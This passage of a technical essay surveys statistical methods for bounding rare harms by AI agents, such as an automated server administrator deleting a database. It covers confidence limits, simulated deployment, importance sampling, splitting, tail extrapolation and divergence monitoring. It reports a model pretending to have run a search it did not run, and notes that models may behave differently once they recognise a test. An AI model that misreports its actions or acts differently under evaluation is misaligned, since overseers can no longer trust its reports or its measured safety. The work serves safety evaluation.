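If a harm has probability $p$ in each session, the probability that $n$ independent sessions all avoid it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, that rate is about $3/n$. From 100,000 sessions without a deletion, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence only that operators delete the database in fewer than about 30 sessions per million.

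A record with no deletions doesn't show that the operators ever cause one, so it can't provide a *lower* limit above zero on their rate. The company needs such a limit to claim that a system is at most ten times as dangerous as the operators. Suppose the company keeps recording until it has ten million sessions, which takes almost three years at 10,000 a day, and finds ten deletions. It can then say with 95% confidence that the operators' rate is at least 0.54 per million sessions.

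Pooling records from several companies would be a quicker way to estimate the human rate, but their operators may have different permissions and backups. A company without a usable estimate can still set an absolute limit, such as ten deletions per million sessions, but it won't know how that limit compares with its own operators' rate.

### The system's rate

Showing that the system's rate is below ten deletions per million sessions takes about 300,000 sessions with no deletions, or a month at 10,000 a day. A test that allowed one deletion would need about 474,000 sessions. If the program that checks the logs misses a fifth of deletions, the test that allows none would need 375,000.

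These figures assume the human rate is known to be one in a million. If we use its lower limit of 0.54 per million instead, the system's rate has to be below 5.4 per million, and showing that takes about 552,000 clean sessions. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has a confidence of at least 90%. A system exactly as safe as the operators would fail this test 42% of the time by deleting at least one database.

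The sessions also have to resemble real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, generated a new reply with a newer model, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast their rates in actual use. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five, but the worst was 21 times too low. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. An error of that size would hide the complete loss of a tenfold margin. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one.

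A system may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A model asked to tell tests from real use labelled at least 98.9% of runs from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for the regenerated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

The same researchers looked for harms they had not listed in advance. They audited about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 in real use and found no new kind of misbehaviour. For a single known harm, finding no cases in a sample of that size would give an upper limit of about four per million replies. Their limit for unknown kinds was higher, at 29 per million, because they assumed they would reliably notice a new kind in the audit only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such kinds.

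### Can a classifier find the difference?

Another approach is to train a classifier to distinguish the system's sessions from the operators', but it can't learn to recognise a rare harm that is missing from its data. If a system deletes ten databases per million sessions, 100,000 of its sessions will contain one deletion on average, and none 37% of the time. So even if the classifier does no better than guessing, the system's behaviour may not be safely close to the operators'.

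Even the best possible classifier would barely beat guessing. Suppose it sees one session from the system and one from the operators, and has to pick out the system's. If the system behaves exactly like the operators except that it deletes the database in 1% of sessions, the classifier is right 50.5% of the time. If the system deletes the database in ten sessions per million, the classifier is right 50.0005% of the time.

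Williams and colleagues tested how realistic their simulated coding tools were by showing a model a real and a simulated continuation of the same work. The model mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time. This is strong evidence of realism in ordinary sessions, but we would expect the same score if 1% of the simulated continuations contained an obvious disaster and the rest were indistinguishable from real ones.

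### Making the harm common, then correcting for it

*Importance sampling* needs far fewer sessions. The tester builds an altered system $g$ that causes the harm often, runs it, and gives each session a weight that corrects for the alteration:

$$P_\pi(E)=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim g}\!\left[\frac{\pi(e)}{g(e)}\,\mathbf{1}_E(e)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_E(e)$ is one if session $e$ contains the harm and zero otherwise. The servers' randomness cancels in the ratio, so the tester needs only the probabilities that the two systems give to the commands. Suppose the real system deletes a database in one session per million and the altered system in half of its sessions. If the alteration makes every kind of deletion 500,000 times more common, the tester can estimate the real system's rate to within about 3% from a thousand sessions of the altered system. Ordinary sampling would need about a billion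 sessions for the same precision.

The method assumes that the altered system covers every important way the harm happens. Suppose the real system deletes one database per million sessions while clearing a full disk, and nine per million by running a command on the wrong server. If the alteration makes only the first mistake common, a thousand sessions with the altered system will most likely contain no wrong-server deletions, and the estimate will be one deletion per million sessions instead of ten.

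Wu and Hilton (2024) tested importance sampling on three small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They estimated the probability that a random input would make a chosen token the model's top prediction. They used about 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model. One importance sampling method changed each input token separately, and another searched for combinations of tokens. Both beat the alternatives, with the first doing better on smaller models and the second on larger ones. But this test was much simpler than a server session, because the inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens and the event was a single output token.

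In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to harmful answers. They made a model less likely to refuse by adding a vector to its internal activations. This matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that the rate measured for one request does little to predict the rate for similar requests. Microsoft's Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia roughly once in a million tries, but the estimated rate for the worst of 25 rewordings was 19%.

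*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered model's weights. Most of the tests estimated the probability that a given word appears in a generated text, because that probability can be calculated independently. For events with probabilities between 10 and 100 in a billion, the method needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true value, while ordinary sampling needed about 92 million. Including training, the method still used roughly 950 times less computation. When the event required three words in any order, the largest reduction in computation, including training, was only elevenfold.

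Estimating such rare events to within a factor of ten is impressive, but that error is as large as the margin in question. If the estimate is three deletions per million, the true rate could be as low as 0.3 per million or as high as 30.

### Following sessions towards the harm

*Splitting* methods sample from the real system but concentrate on sessions that seem to be heading for harm. Suppose one session in 100 reaches a nearly full disk, one in 100 of those has no remaining snapshots, and one in 100 of those ends in a deletion. A tester can estimate each step from a few thousand sessions and multiply the results to get a probability of one in a million for the whole sequence.

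*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses partly written responses at checkpoints and groups them by how likely they seem to end badly. It copies responses in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The resulting estimate of how often responses end badly is correct on average however the groups are formed, but it needs fewer samples than ordinary testing only if the groups separate dangerous responses from safe ones. They may fail to do so when an operator is about to run a correct-looking command on the wrong server, because the text so far can look safe.

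*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce excessively long responses. The method needs no access to a model's internals. The rates apply to artificial prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in deployment.

### Extrapolating from milder cases

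Importance sampling and splitting must produce the harm at least once to give an estimate above zero, but Wu and Hilton's *activation extrapolation* can give one without producing it. The method records a network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. Combining every first part with every second part turns 65,536 recorded activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than fitting a bell curve.

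The method assumes that the two parts are independent, even in the tail. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, and they find that the method tends to overestimate rare probabilities. They also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the true answers, which a real tester wouldn't have. Their own method, which uses splitting on activations, was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates counted for more, as they would in a safety test. The new method also assumes that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations is still accurate in the tail.

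*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates across inputs instead. It estimates the probability $p$ that each test input triggers the harm, converts $p$ to a score $-\ln(-\ln p)$, and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores. The line relates each score to the logarithm of the share of inputs that score higher. The table applies this method to invented figures for the server administrator.

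| Share of situations | Deletion probability in those situations is at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Their forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful output across a deployment were typically off by a factor of about 20.

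The forecasts assume that test and deployment inputs come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test cases already follow the pattern of the extreme tail. If the system deletes databases mainly when it finds a hostile note, and no test log contains such a note, the line fitted to the ten worst cases describes a different kind of accident.

None of these methods helps estimate the operators' rate, because nobody can make an altered copy of a person or calculate the probability that a person would type a given session. The company might therefore need only a few thousand sessions to estimate the system's rate but ten million to estimate the operators' rate, which the system's rate is supposed to stay close to.

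### Warning signs during training

Developers who train a system from a model of the operators, $\hat H$, can calculate the log-ratio $\ln(\pi(e)/\hat H(e))$ for each session the system produces. The average over sessions estimates the reverse KL divergence. Suppose three sessions in 100,000 have a log-ratio of 9.2, so the system is about 10,000 times as likely to produce them as $\hat H$ is. They add less than 0.0003 to the average, so the largest values are worth recording separately and those sessions are worth reading. A large ratio doesn't necessarily indicate danger, since a system that always words its log entries the same way can also produce one.

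The estimated divergence depends on whose sessions the developers use. If a system deletes the database in 1% of sessions and the operators do so in one session in a million, the chi-squared divergence is about 100. But an estimate from 100,000 operator recordings that contain no deletion would be about 0.0001, even if the developers knew every ratio exactly. Yang and colleagues demonstrate the same failure in a small example, where most batches miss the region that contributes most to the divergence. They warn that the weights in a batch can look stable while the true divergence is arbitrarily large.

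The absence of large ratios among the system's own sessions does support a limited claim. If none of $n$ independent sessions from the finished system has a ratio above ten, such sessions make up less than about $3/n$ of its behaviour, with 95% confidence. For every harm $E$, including harms that nobody has listed,

$$P_\pi(E)\;\le\;10\,P_{\hat H}(E)+\frac{3}{n}.$$

The first term covers sessions with ratios up to ten, and the second covers all the others. Few useful systems would pass this test, because slight increases in each command's probability multiply over a session. The limit also depends on the model $\hat H$. If $\hat H$ gives deletions a probability of ten per million, as Laplace's rule does after 100,000 clean recordings, then the limit is still 110 deletions per million after 300,000 sessions without a ratio above ten.
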